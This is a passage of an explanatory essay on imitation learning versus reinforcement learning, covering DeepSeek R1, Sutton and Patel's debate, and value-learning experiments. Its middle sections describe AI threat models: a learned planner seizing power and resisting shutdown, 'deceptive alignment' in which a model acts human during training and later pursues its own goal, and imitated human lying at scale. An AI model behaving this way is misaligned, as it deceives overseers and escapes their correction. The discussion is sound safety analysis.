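| R1-Zero, reward only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1, after first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
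| R1, after first round of reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1, after second set of demonstrations | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, after second round of reward | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

Before this training, the base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. Training on just a few thousand demonstrations raised that to 59.0%. R1-Zero, trained with reward alone, reached 77.9%. The finished R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and clearly lower on the CNMO, so there is little evidence that demonstrations raised the model's limit in mathematics.

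Demonstrations helped more with readability, general writing and following instructions than with mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at general writing. It followed instructions much less well than R1 did after training on its first demonstrations. This makes sense, because R1-Zero was not rewarded for being readable, and demonstrations can convey qualities that the designers of a reward left out.

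Guo and colleagues left demonstrations out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping R1's first set of demonstrations small, which was done so that the model's style could develop through reinforcement learning. The guide describes DeepSeek's procedure as the standard reference for training reasoning models by reward.

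Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text, although it skipped the chosen demonstrations. This earlier training let it solve about one AIME problem in six from the start, often enough for reinforcement learning to begin improving it. A network with random weights would output gibberish, and its chance of stumbling on a correct solution would be far smaller than the robot's one in a million. The DeepSeek comparison therefore shows that a language model already trained on human text can do without further imitation, but it doesn't test whether a model could learn without that initial training.

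Once reinforcement learning has found a good method, other learners can copy it. DeepSeek used its large model's reasoning to train smaller models, which did better than the ordinary versions of the same models. People can also learn from machines this way. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 1,155 people worked on puzzles in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. People rarely discover this strategy themselves because they avoid losses, but the participants easily learned it from machines and passed it on.

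### Agents that learn to copy

The engineers of AlphaGo and R1 decided when each program would imitate. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), agents instead learned to imitate through reinforcement learning, because copying helped them earn rewards.

The agents moved around a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for each sphere it entered in the correct order and lost a point for entering a wrong one. The order changed from one episode to the next, so an agent couldn't memorise it during training. It had to experiment or watch an expert, which during training was a simple program with access to the order. The expert disappeared from time to time, so agents scored better if they remembered what it had done.

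In the simplest version, with four spheres, the agents went through four phases. At first they wandered and scored little. Then they learned to follow the expert, but did poorly without it. Next they learned to remember the order and carry on after the expert had gone. Finally they learned to work out the order by experimenting, and no longer needed the expert.

Bhoopchand and colleagues tracked these changes with a measure of how much an agent gained from the expert:

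½ (*A*_full − *A*_solo) / *E* + ½ (*A*_half − *A*_solo) / *E*

*E* is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, none of it, or only the first half. An agent that can only follow matches the expert while it is present and scores nothing afterwards, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the expert's behaviour gives 1, and one that doesn't need the expert gives 0. During training, the measure rose to 0.75, approached 1 and then fell back towards 0, while the agents' scores kept rising and by the end exceeded the expert's.

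Agents that trained without an expert scored nothing. Wrong guesses lost them points, so they learned to avoid the spheres altogether. In the ten-step example, failed tries only wasted time, but when failure is penalized, a learner can conclude that it should stop trying, and then it will never find the reward however long it trains. In this task, agents could learn to experiment successfully only after they had learned to copy.

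The full version of the method also worked in more complicated landscapes that were new to the agents, and with a human expert. The setting still made imitation easy, because the expert always knew the answer and copying the expert always helped.

### Sutton and Patel on whether imitation is basic

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for starting with imitation to Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award. Sutton denied that children learn this way. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being given examples of which movements to make, and that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". In his view, animals learn to predict what will happen, and they learn by trial and error what to do about it. He regarded school as an exception that a theory of learning should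 ignore, remarking that squirrels learn without it.

Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them. Nobody could reason all this out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on what they do. Sutton accepted this, but called such learning "a small thing" on top of prediction and trial and error.

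Experiments on children give some support to both views. It is uncertain whether newborns copy anyone, which weakens the view that imitation comes first. But preschoolers will tap a transparent box because an adult did, even though the tapping serves no purpose, and children copied unusual attacks on a Bobo doll without being rewarded. Sutton's remark that psychologists' accounts of learning contain "nothing like imitation" is therefore wrong about humans.

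A narrower version of Sutton's claim, that imitation grows out of more general kinds of learning, is more plausible. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, argue that trial and error in the right environment is enough to produce imitation, as it did in the agents that learned to follow an expert between spheres. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that, in people, one general mechanism for learning from reward can explain several habits that researchers had treated separately, such as copying the majority and copying successful people. If this is right, imitation isn't basic, but it may still be the fastest way to learn once a learner has acquired it.

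Sutton also objected to imitation as a starting point for AI. Patel had suggested that pretraining gives a language model a *prior*, a set of reasonable first guesses, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a guess about some truth. He argued that a model that only continues text has no goal, so nothing it produces counts as right or wrong, and it therefore has no truth to guess about.

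This describes pretraining by itself reasonably well, but developers can add a goal later and test whether the guesses were good. DeepSeek's base model was pretrained without the goal of winning mathematics contests, yet its guesses were good enough for training with rewards to raise its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Sutton's remaining argument came from the history of AI. "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's 2019 essay, argues that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. In the interview, Sutton agreed that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge and add experience later, but said that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them. Sutton pointed to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that improved on it without using human knowledge.

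Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that AlphaGo had beaten every human player despite learning from human games. On this view, human data may stop being useful at a large enough scale, but it needn't do harm. Patel compared it to fossil fuels, which won't last but got civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. The essay also applies the exploration argument to language models, since a reward at the end of an answer provides very few bits of information, even if the answer is tens of thousands of tokens long. Patel argued that without a prior from human data, nobody could have used reward to train a model to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

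Patel also described imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, but this comparison hides the main advantage of demonstrations. Pretraining gives a model the token that actually came next, whatever the model predicted, while reinforcement learning gives it only a score for its own attempt. That difference is why the ten-step robot benefits from watching somebody do the task.

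On other points, Patel came to agree with Sutton that language models don't keep learning while in use, that they need vastly more data than animals do, and that the supply of human data is limited. He expected that whatever eventually replaces language models would probably follow Sutton's vision.

Progress since then has supported Patel's view that a good start is valuable. Developers still generally train reasoning models on human text first and then with rewards. Models trained in this order have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so starting from human knowledge clearly didn't limit them to what humans already knew.

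These successes are weaker evidence about the rest of Sutton's position. Sutton had already set mathematics apart in the interview, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of known assumptions, while a learner in the physical world has to discover what its actions do. Mathematics resembles Go in that a computer can easily check an attempt and a failed one harms nobody. A system that learned from experience throughout might do better still, but nobody has built one that can be compared with today's language models.

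### Learning quickly and behaving well

A learner that starts quickly by imitating won't necessarily end up behaving well. A demonstration shortens the search for any sequence of actions, including a harmful one. If the ten steps were a way of emptying somebody's bank account, watching a thief would save the robot the same million tries. In the tournament, copying worked because agents displayed whatever earned them the most, so if the successful agents had been cheats, copying would have spread cheating.

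DeepSeek's R1 shows a similar gap between ability and conduct. Demonstrations made it better at following instructions, but a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones. Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as moderate compared with other leading models, and warned that if a user gets past its safeguards, its stronger reasoning can make a dangerous plan more practical.

A learner may also lose good conduct it picked up at the start as it trains further. The expert in the sphere experiment always passed through the centre of each sphere, because that was easier to program. Touching the edge earned the same point, so the agents eventually found quicker routes. This did no harm, but if passing through the centre had been a courtesy to other agents, training on the same reward would still have led them to drop it.

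## Arguments over whether a machine that imitates people would be safe

Although imitation doesn't guarantee good conduct, some researchers think it would prevent the worst outcome people fear from advanced AI, in which a very capable system takes control of the world and lets everyone die. They reason that people don't do this, so a machine that acts like a person wouldn't either.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a machine trained only to predict what a human would do, and which then acts on its predictions, would probably not pose an existential risk.

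1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would cause or allow everyone's death.
3. A machine that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.
4. An advanced imitator imitates humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not do both.

People often dismiss warnings about AI by saying that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what we want. Cohen and Hutter think this is a bad answer for reinforcement learning agents, which might know what we want and still do whatever earns the most reward. The answer works better for an imitator, which is trained only to reproduce human behaviour accurately.

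The fourth step is the easiest to doubt because, as the theorems on cloning showed, a learner can match its demonstrator on average and still do something terrible on rare occasions. Cohen and Hutter reply that training pushes the imitator towards a safe target, so anyone who expects disaster should explain in detail how training would miss it. They answer six such explanations, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own.

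### A planner without human limits

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised one of these worries in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People plan, so a learner that predicts their decisions well has probably learned something like their planning. The copy won't be exact, and the learner may be biased toward a simpler version. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, or can get only so much value from any outcome, and the learner might infer a planner without those limits.

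A woman raising money for a new school roof might make phone calls, write letters and go home at six. A planner that aims only to raise as much money as possible by any means is simpler to describe than one that also has her scruples and her wish to go home for supper. But such a planner would have reason to seize power and to stop anyone switching it off, since both would help it raise money.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings rule out an unlimited planner. No human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task, and even very thorough human work looks nothing like that. A preference for simplicity only makes the unlimited planner more probable at first. Suppose its description is 100 bits shorter than the accurate description of the woman. Under a standard rule for favouring simplicity, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. If the accurate description gives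 each of her recorded actions twice the probability that the planner's description does, the two are equally probable after 100 actions, and after 200 the accurate description is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

Krueger has answered that a neural network doesn't compare complete hypotheses like this. It might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and would be dangerous in between. But when developers train a network on recordings, they only compare its outputs with what the person did, so a half-trained planner can't act on the world. The danger would arise if developers released the network too soon, or if the planner could somehow protect itself from further training. Krueger also allows that mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless, and is quite uncertain about the whole problem.

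Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued that a machine that can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan, and might then plan to control people. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a manager's next email, an imitator may have to work out how she would order computers. It then sends the email she would have sent, and Yudkowsky's argument includes no reason for it to do anything else with the plan.

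Yudkowsky argued earlier that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part that chooses could predict better if it controlled all the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest model of its effects therefore includes only that calculation, and a planner with that model has no reason to look for ways to affect anything else.

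The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that treats its own output as a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody prompted the model with such a story. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. This reply is weaker for smaller crimes, because a thriller writer may know how to word a fraudulent email, and a model with access to an email account could send it.

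Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested a stranger possibility, without claiming that it was likely. A predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another world are generating its data and will later insert harmful "mistakes" to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter respond that these beings would first have to pick out our world from many others, and that a hypothesis without the beings could specify our world more simply.

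### A system that only pretends to imitate

A machine that predicts people perfectly could still be unsafe, because it could use this ability to hide what it is trying to do. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it *deceptive alignment*. Suppose training produces a network containing a planner with some goal of its own. The planner works out that developers are training it and will change its weights if it doesn't act like a human. It therefore does what a human would do until training ends, and then pursues its goal.

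This worry is harder to answer than Krueger's because the recordings can't provide evidence for an honest imitator over such a planner. Both would give the same outputs during training.

Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deceptive alignment could happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter extended the argument to imitators and gave two replies to it. One is that a deceptive planner inside the network would need very specific beliefs: that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how its weights change, and that it will later have a chance to act freely. None of these beliefs helps it predict the next human action. A planner that evolved to make good predictions could treat the world as ending when the calculation ends.

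This reply is weaker for a language model than for a robot that copies arm movements. A great deal of text describes how developers train and test AI models, so a model has to learn those facts to predict the text well. Such knowledge would therefore no longer be unlikely, although the model could have it without containing a planner that applies it to itself.

Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler, or put its weights to better use. They argue that to pass as human, the network must have some part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner is useful only for passing on that part's answer, which requires no planning.

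They compare this to a network that learns to identify both what is in a picture and who performed a piece of music. If developers stop training it on music, it gradually loses the ability to identify musicians as its weights adapt to pictures. The planner couldn't easily prevent something similar from happening to it, because its only choice is whether to approve the human answer, which gives it little control over how training changes thousands or millions of weights.

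Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument decisive, since it depends on how developers build the network. Training also changes weights only to the extent that they affect the network's errors, so it might barely change a planner that doesn't interfere with the network's output. The argument gives a reason to think pretence is less likely in imitators than Hubinger's discussion might suggest, but it doesn't show how much less likely.

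### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Researchers can design an imitator and prove a limit on the harm it does, rather than argue about what training will probably produce. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves such a limit for a world that never restarts, where one early mistake can change everything that follows. Most earlier theorems assume that the learner starts again after each run.

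The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each a complete account of how the demonstrator might act. It gives each candidate π a starting weight *w*(π), and the weights add up to 1. Each time the demonstrator acts, candidates that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator then shortlists every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. A smaller α makes the shortlist longer and the imitator more cautious.

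Let *h* be everything that has happened so far. The imitator takes each action *u* on its own with the lowest probability that any candidate on the shortlist gives it:

*q*(*u* | *h*) = min π(*u* | *h*), over all π on the shortlist

If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the probability left over:

θ(*h*) = 1 − Σ *q*(*u* | *h*), summed over all actions *u*

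For example, suppose one candidate model of a driver assigns a 70% probability to braking and 30% to swerving, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes 60% of the time, swerves 30% of the time and asks the remaining 10%. If either model assigned swerving a probability of zero, the imitator would never swerve without asking. By the same rule, a girl who wasn't sure why her father gives coins to people with cups would ask him before dropping one into somebody's coffee.

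Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so questions become rare but may never stop. They also prove that the demonstrator's true policy π\* stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*(π\*).

Their main result concerns any event that someone might consider dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it would happen within *t* steps if the demonstrator made every choice. The probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while π\* stays on the shortlist, is at most

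*K* / (3 log *z* − 3 log log(1 + *z*))³

where *K* = *t*²*A*(24/*w*(π\*) + 12)/α³, *A* is the number of possible actions, and *z* = (*K*/*p*)^(1/3) / 3. As *p* approaches zero, so does this bound. The theorem puts no ceiling on how bad the event can be, which matters for disasters. If a careful driver would almost never cause a certain kind of crash, the imitator is also unlikely to cause it, even if the driver has never explained what is wrong with it.

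However, the bound falls extremely slowly as the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event falls. For a single choice between two actions, with two equally likely candidates and α = 0.05, the formula gives a probability below 100% only if that chance is less than about 1 in 10⁴³. The guarantee is therefore important in principle but useless for setting a safety standard in practice.

The imitator did much better in a simulation than the formula guarantees. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate policies. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

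The theorem requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the starting list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic for a human. The world must also respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Someone has to set α well below *w*(π\*) without knowing *w*(π\*), and the paper gives no general advice on estimating it. If α shrinks in proportion to *w*(π\*), halving that starting weight makes *K* about 16 times as large. The imitator can raise this weight by watching the demonstrator for a while before acting. The demonstrator must also stay available indefinitely, and tracking every candidate on a realistic list takes far too much computing.

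### Human motives with more than human power

Even an accurate imitator of people might be dangerous if it had powers that no person has had. When Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one commenter agreed with its conclusion but objected to its first premise. The commenter argued that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so the absence of such cases is little evidence about who would take control if they could. We have no record of how people behave with that much power, so an imitator would have no examples of it to copy.

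A defender of the paper replied that most people don't want extreme power. Someone who received $10 million would have little reason to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. There would also probably be many imitators gaining power gradually, so one could not easily dominate the rest. The commenter doubted that people are so modest and expected more than 10% of them to take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get away with it.

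Neither side had data, but the objection seems right about control, since many rulers have taken as much power as they could get. The objection is weaker against the second premise, because even most tyrants want subjects, and hardly anyone wants their own family to die. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction can therefore still hold, but an imitator that enslaved everyone would also be a catastrophe, and their argument gives less reason to rule that out.

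One commenter thought imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't become powerful enough to take over. That is much less reassuring than good motives would be, because developers can run many copies of a program, and run them faster than any human thinks. A machine that matches one person in each decision could therefore have far more influence than one person.

### Going beyond what people can do

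Imitation also limits what a machine can achieve. For example, a perfect copy of a chess player plays no better than the player. An imitator of many people can combine their skills and avoid some of their mistakes, but its training still rewards it for doing what a human would do, even when it could do better. Cohen and Hutter accept this limit and contrast imitators with agents that developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible."

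Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation learning has a severe limit. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing a group of brilliant people in a data centre for the equivalent of a century, after which they would come out with entirely new sciences. An imitator might copy what a person knows today, but Byrnes doubts that it could copy how people keep discovering things.

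Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement, improving over a million steps. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict the program's every move during that time. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes expects it won't keep improving as the program would. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of further changes without changing its own weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks no practical one could.

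Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it can build on its earlier conclusions without any change to its weights. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. If someone gave it a textbook, the chapter on eigenvectors would make no sense to it, because it wouldn't have absorbed the chapter on matrices. Any notes it wrote would just be more pages it couldn't understand. The commenter replied that a model could learn to write notes that suit the way it reads, and that much useful research doesn't need concepts this new.

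Another commenter argued that the real obstacle is the transformer, which can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces each token. A different network with a large, changeable memory might be able to imitate learning itself. Byrnes accepted that such a network could exist in principle but doubted that anyone could train it. One commenter reported that a network had learned to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines. It was trained on runs of 50 steps and continued to learn correctly up to step 100. This shows that a network can imitate a learning process in a very simple case, which is far short of inventing a new science.

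The theorems that AI models have proved don't settle the dispute, because developers trained those models with rewards as well as on human text. If Byrnes is right, developers who want open-ended discovery will have to add some other kind of learning. Byrnes argues that they then lose Cohen and Hutter's assurance, which applies only to pure imitators. For example, an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts will soon stop being nice if developers then train it to maximise its score.

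A researcher who hoped to build safe AI from imitators replied that a good enough imitation of a human would also learn as a human learns, so developers wouldn't need to give it a separate goal, such as maximising a score. Byrnes asked why developers couldn't then run a million fast copies of a good researcher to solve AI safety. The researcher answered that faithful imitation might break down over the equivalent of a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long and the right behaviour is unclear. This is a significant concession, because the longer an imitator keeps learning, the less human behaviour there is to compare it with.

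Developers already try to combine the two kinds of training by rewarding a language model for good results and penalising it for straying from what its imitative starting model would probably do. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell conclude in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this method can't reliably control an advanced agent. In a strange situation, a predictor that accurately represents its uncertainty about what a person would do has to give some probability to many odd actions. If it gives a harmful action one chance in a thousand, an agent that always takes that action in the situation incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 7, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the starting model instead. It underestimates the probability of doubtful actions, so it can give the harmful one zero probability.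 So far, it needs too much computing to use without approximations.

Byrnes's argument doesn't show that an agent with added learning would be unsafe. The Pac-Man agent might stay nice to the ghosts if the reward penalised eating them. But someone would then have to work out what to reward, which is one of the difficulties that made imitation attractive.

### A safe imitator can still behave badly

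Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, they have shown only that an imitator is unlikely to kill everyone, because very few people would. Most people lie sometimes and many are occasionally cruel, so by the same reasoning an imitator is likely to behave that way too, unless developers choose their demonstrators carefully.

Scale makes this worse. A salesman who lies to one customer in fifty and serves twenty a day tells about two or three lies a week. A perfect copy that serves a million customers a day tells 20,000 lies a day. The theorem about the imitator that asks does not rule out these lies, because it concerns events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The imitator would have no reason to ask whether it should lie, because every plausible account of the salesman predicts that he sometimes lies.

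Better demonstrators would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because a perfect imitator would copy their faults too. For example, a father who gives coins to beggars may also lie to ticket inspectors.

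## Experiments in which artificial agents learn values and norms by watching

Researchers have built agents that infer what people value from how they behave, because copying behaviour alone can fail when the setting changes. For example, a robot that copies how a cook passes onions to a colleague through a hatch on her left will drop them in a kitchen with the hatch on the right. A robot that has worked out what the cook wants will look for the hatch instead. These agents often use inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding goals that would explain the behaviour.

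### Several goals behind the same choices

Suppose an agent watches Ana share biscuits with a friend. Each time, she chooses between two options. In the first two rows of the table, the agent sees her choose the first option. The four columns on the right show which option she would choose under each of four possible goals.

| Biscuits for Ana and for her friend | Largest total | Equal shares | Most for whoever gets least | Most for the friend |
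|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, or 8 and 0 (seen) | First | First | First | First |
| 4 and 4, or 6 and 1 (seen) | First | First | First | First |
| 5 and 5, or 6 and 9 (not seen) | Second | First | Second | Second |
| 5 and 5, or 3 and 9 (not seen) | Second | First | First | Second |
| 5 and 5, or 9 and 4 (not seen) | Second | First | First | First |

Both of Ana's choices fit all four goals, so an agent that saw her repeat them a thousand times would learn nothing new. To tell the goals apart, the agent would have to ask her or see her choose between options like those in the last three rows. Even then, she might only want to look generous, in which case her choices would depend on who was watching.

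An agent that wrongly guesses what a person wants can do worse than one that copies what the person does. If Ana wants equal shares and the agent concludes that she wants the largest total, it will take nine biscuits on her behalf and leave her friend with four.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) give a more serious example in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. Someone who cooperates with a few members of another group may care about everyone fairly equally, or may strongly favour their own group and happen to have a few friends outside it.

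### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could learn how altruistic a group is. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online game. They expected the Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist.

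Each participant controlled one of two cooks in separate kitchens and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. The cook on the left had onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right had to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens for the other to take, but lost time by doing so. Participants played on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. They did not know that a program controlled the other cook. When that cook was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the counter empty-handed.

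In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

In the second round, the program gave onions to half the participants and none to the others. Those who received help roughly doubled their own sharing in the third round, while the rest shared about as much as before. Everyone had worked in the harder kitchen by then, so sympathy for the cook there can't explain the difference. The program's example may have made people more generous, or they may have wanted to return a favour.

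Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on recordings of the Latino participants and another on recordings of the White participants. They used 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. The algorithm described each moment with 18 numbers that recorded, for example, the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. It adjusted its estimate of the reward function so that an agent trained with that function would reach situations similar to those the participants reached.

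Both inferred reward functions gave a high value to having onions in one's own pot. With that value set to 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function inferred from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one inferred from White participants. For comparison, the researchers assigned 1 to a fully altruistic agent and 0 to one that never shares. The figures depend on the features and scaling that the researchers chose, so they don't mean that one group cared three times as much as the other.

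The next tests measured whether the learned values carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder, the reward function learned from Latino participants still favoured sharing more than the other reward function did. A more ambitious test replaced onions with money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had expenses averaging 1.2 units a step. The richer agent's pay roughly covered its expenses, while the poorer agent's covered only about a fifth. The richer agent used the values inferred from the cooking game, plus a penalty for running out of money. It donated more often when it had the Latino participants' values, but agents with either group's values tended to donate when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

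Good conduct requires transferring values to new situations, but here the researchers did the hardest part of the transfer by hand. They decided that "other agent has onion" in the game corresponded to "other agent has the resource" in the new task, and carried the value across. An agent that gains 0.27 when another has money will naturally donate more than one that gains 0.08. No people played the new task, so nobody checked whether Latino people would donate more in it than White people.

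The study also covers only two groups in one country, and its game offered only one obvious way to be kind. Participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lost them points but no money. Gender complicates the comparison between the groups. Men shared more than women, a difference about twice as large as the overall difference between the groups, and 48% of the Latino participants were men compared with 22% of the White participants. Oliveira and colleagues report that the group difference remained significant when they controlled for gender.

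Even if this method worked perfectly, the agent would learn whatever a group values, including its prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering both the behavior the agent learns from and its own actions. Whoever designs the filter then has to decide what counts as good conduct, which the agent was supposed to learn by watching.

### How much weight other people deserve

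The cooking agents inferred a single value for helping one stranger. People have to weigh many others against each other, such as a brother against a neighbour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a child might learn to do this from other people's choices. In their model, person *i* tries to maximise

*U*ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)*R*ᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

*R*ᵢ is the person's own welfare, and the sum covers the welfare of everyone else. The number γᵢ sets how much the person cares about others compared with themselves, and αᵢⱼ sets how much weight they give to person *j*.

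The learner can infer these numbers from people's choices. Suppose there is only one other person, with a weight of 1. Someone who gives up 10 units of welfare so that this person can gain 15 must have a γ above 0.40. If they also refuse to give up 10 so that the other can gain 12, their γ must be below about 0.45. Two choices would then be enough to estimate γ to within about 0.05. Real people don't always choose the option they prefer, so the model assumes only that they are more likely to choose an option the more they prefer it. The learner therefore needs to see more choices.

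A child can't learn a separate weight for every person in the world. The model therefore builds each weight from a few principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ *w*ₚ*f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

Here *f*ₚ is 1 if a certain relationship holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₚ is how much that relationship matters to person *i*. The relationships are being family, belonging to the same group, having cooperated with each other, belonging to the same wider community of cooperative people, and simply being people. Concern for oneself is a sixth principle. The term φᵢⱼ covers personal feelings such as love. A child who sees her aunt make sacrifices for a brother can infer that her aunt values family and predict how her aunt will treat a cousin who hasn't appeared yet. The learner also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar principles, so it can learn about some members by watching others.

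Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested a learner in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, all different and most made by its own family and group. It quickly worked out the principles of the people it saw often, but remained unsure about the other group's principles.

In the model, learning what someone values and adopting those values are separate steps. To adopt values, a learner moves its own principles towards those of the people it cares about, starting with a parent. This explains how values pass between generations, but a learner that only blends other people's values can never produce a new one.

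The model therefore adds a second process, in which the learner changes its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. The paper's example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, and can no longer accept principles under which Jim hardly counts. In one simulation, a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a random person, and concern for people in general became dominant within three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they already met often, the change took about ten generations. Without the second process, values barely changed.

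These results show that the mechanism could work if its assumptions are right. No people took part, and the researchers gave the learner its principles instead of having it discover them. The model also leaves out rules that hold regardless of anyone's welfare, such as never breaking a promise.

### Discovering rules that nobody states

Much of ordinary good conduct consists of local rules that newcomers have to work out, such as where to queue. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI models can infer such rules. The models entered a simulated café on a grid, where six to ten agents were running errands under an unstated rule. The rules included leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag, and filling the seats from left to right. An agent could always break the rule, but everyone would then see a red X on that agent.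 The rules were deliberately arbitrary so that models couldn't just recall them from training.

Each model had 200 steps to watch, act and write down its guess at the rule. It then used its final guess on new errands in the café and in places it hadn't seen, such as a library. The researchers arranged these errands so that the shortest route always broke the rule. The table gives the percentage of errands that a model completed without breaking the rule.

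| | Same place | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Four smaller open models | 0.0 to 3.3 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result on each rule | 88.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, so the main difficulty was discovering the rule. The two best models scored only slightly lower in new places, which suggests that a rule carries over fairly well once a model has put it into words. The human figure covers only half the rules and takes the best result on each from about four people, so an average person may do considerably worse. Developers have since released stronger models.

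The models' guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that contradicted this, none of which drew a red X, but revised its guess only when it received a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on that and their own experience.

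The experiment's design may explain part of this difference. A model's written memory covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps that had led to a penalty. For each step, it recorded whether the model itself was penalized, while other agents' penalties appeared as marks in the image. A model might learn more from other agents if it had better notes on them.

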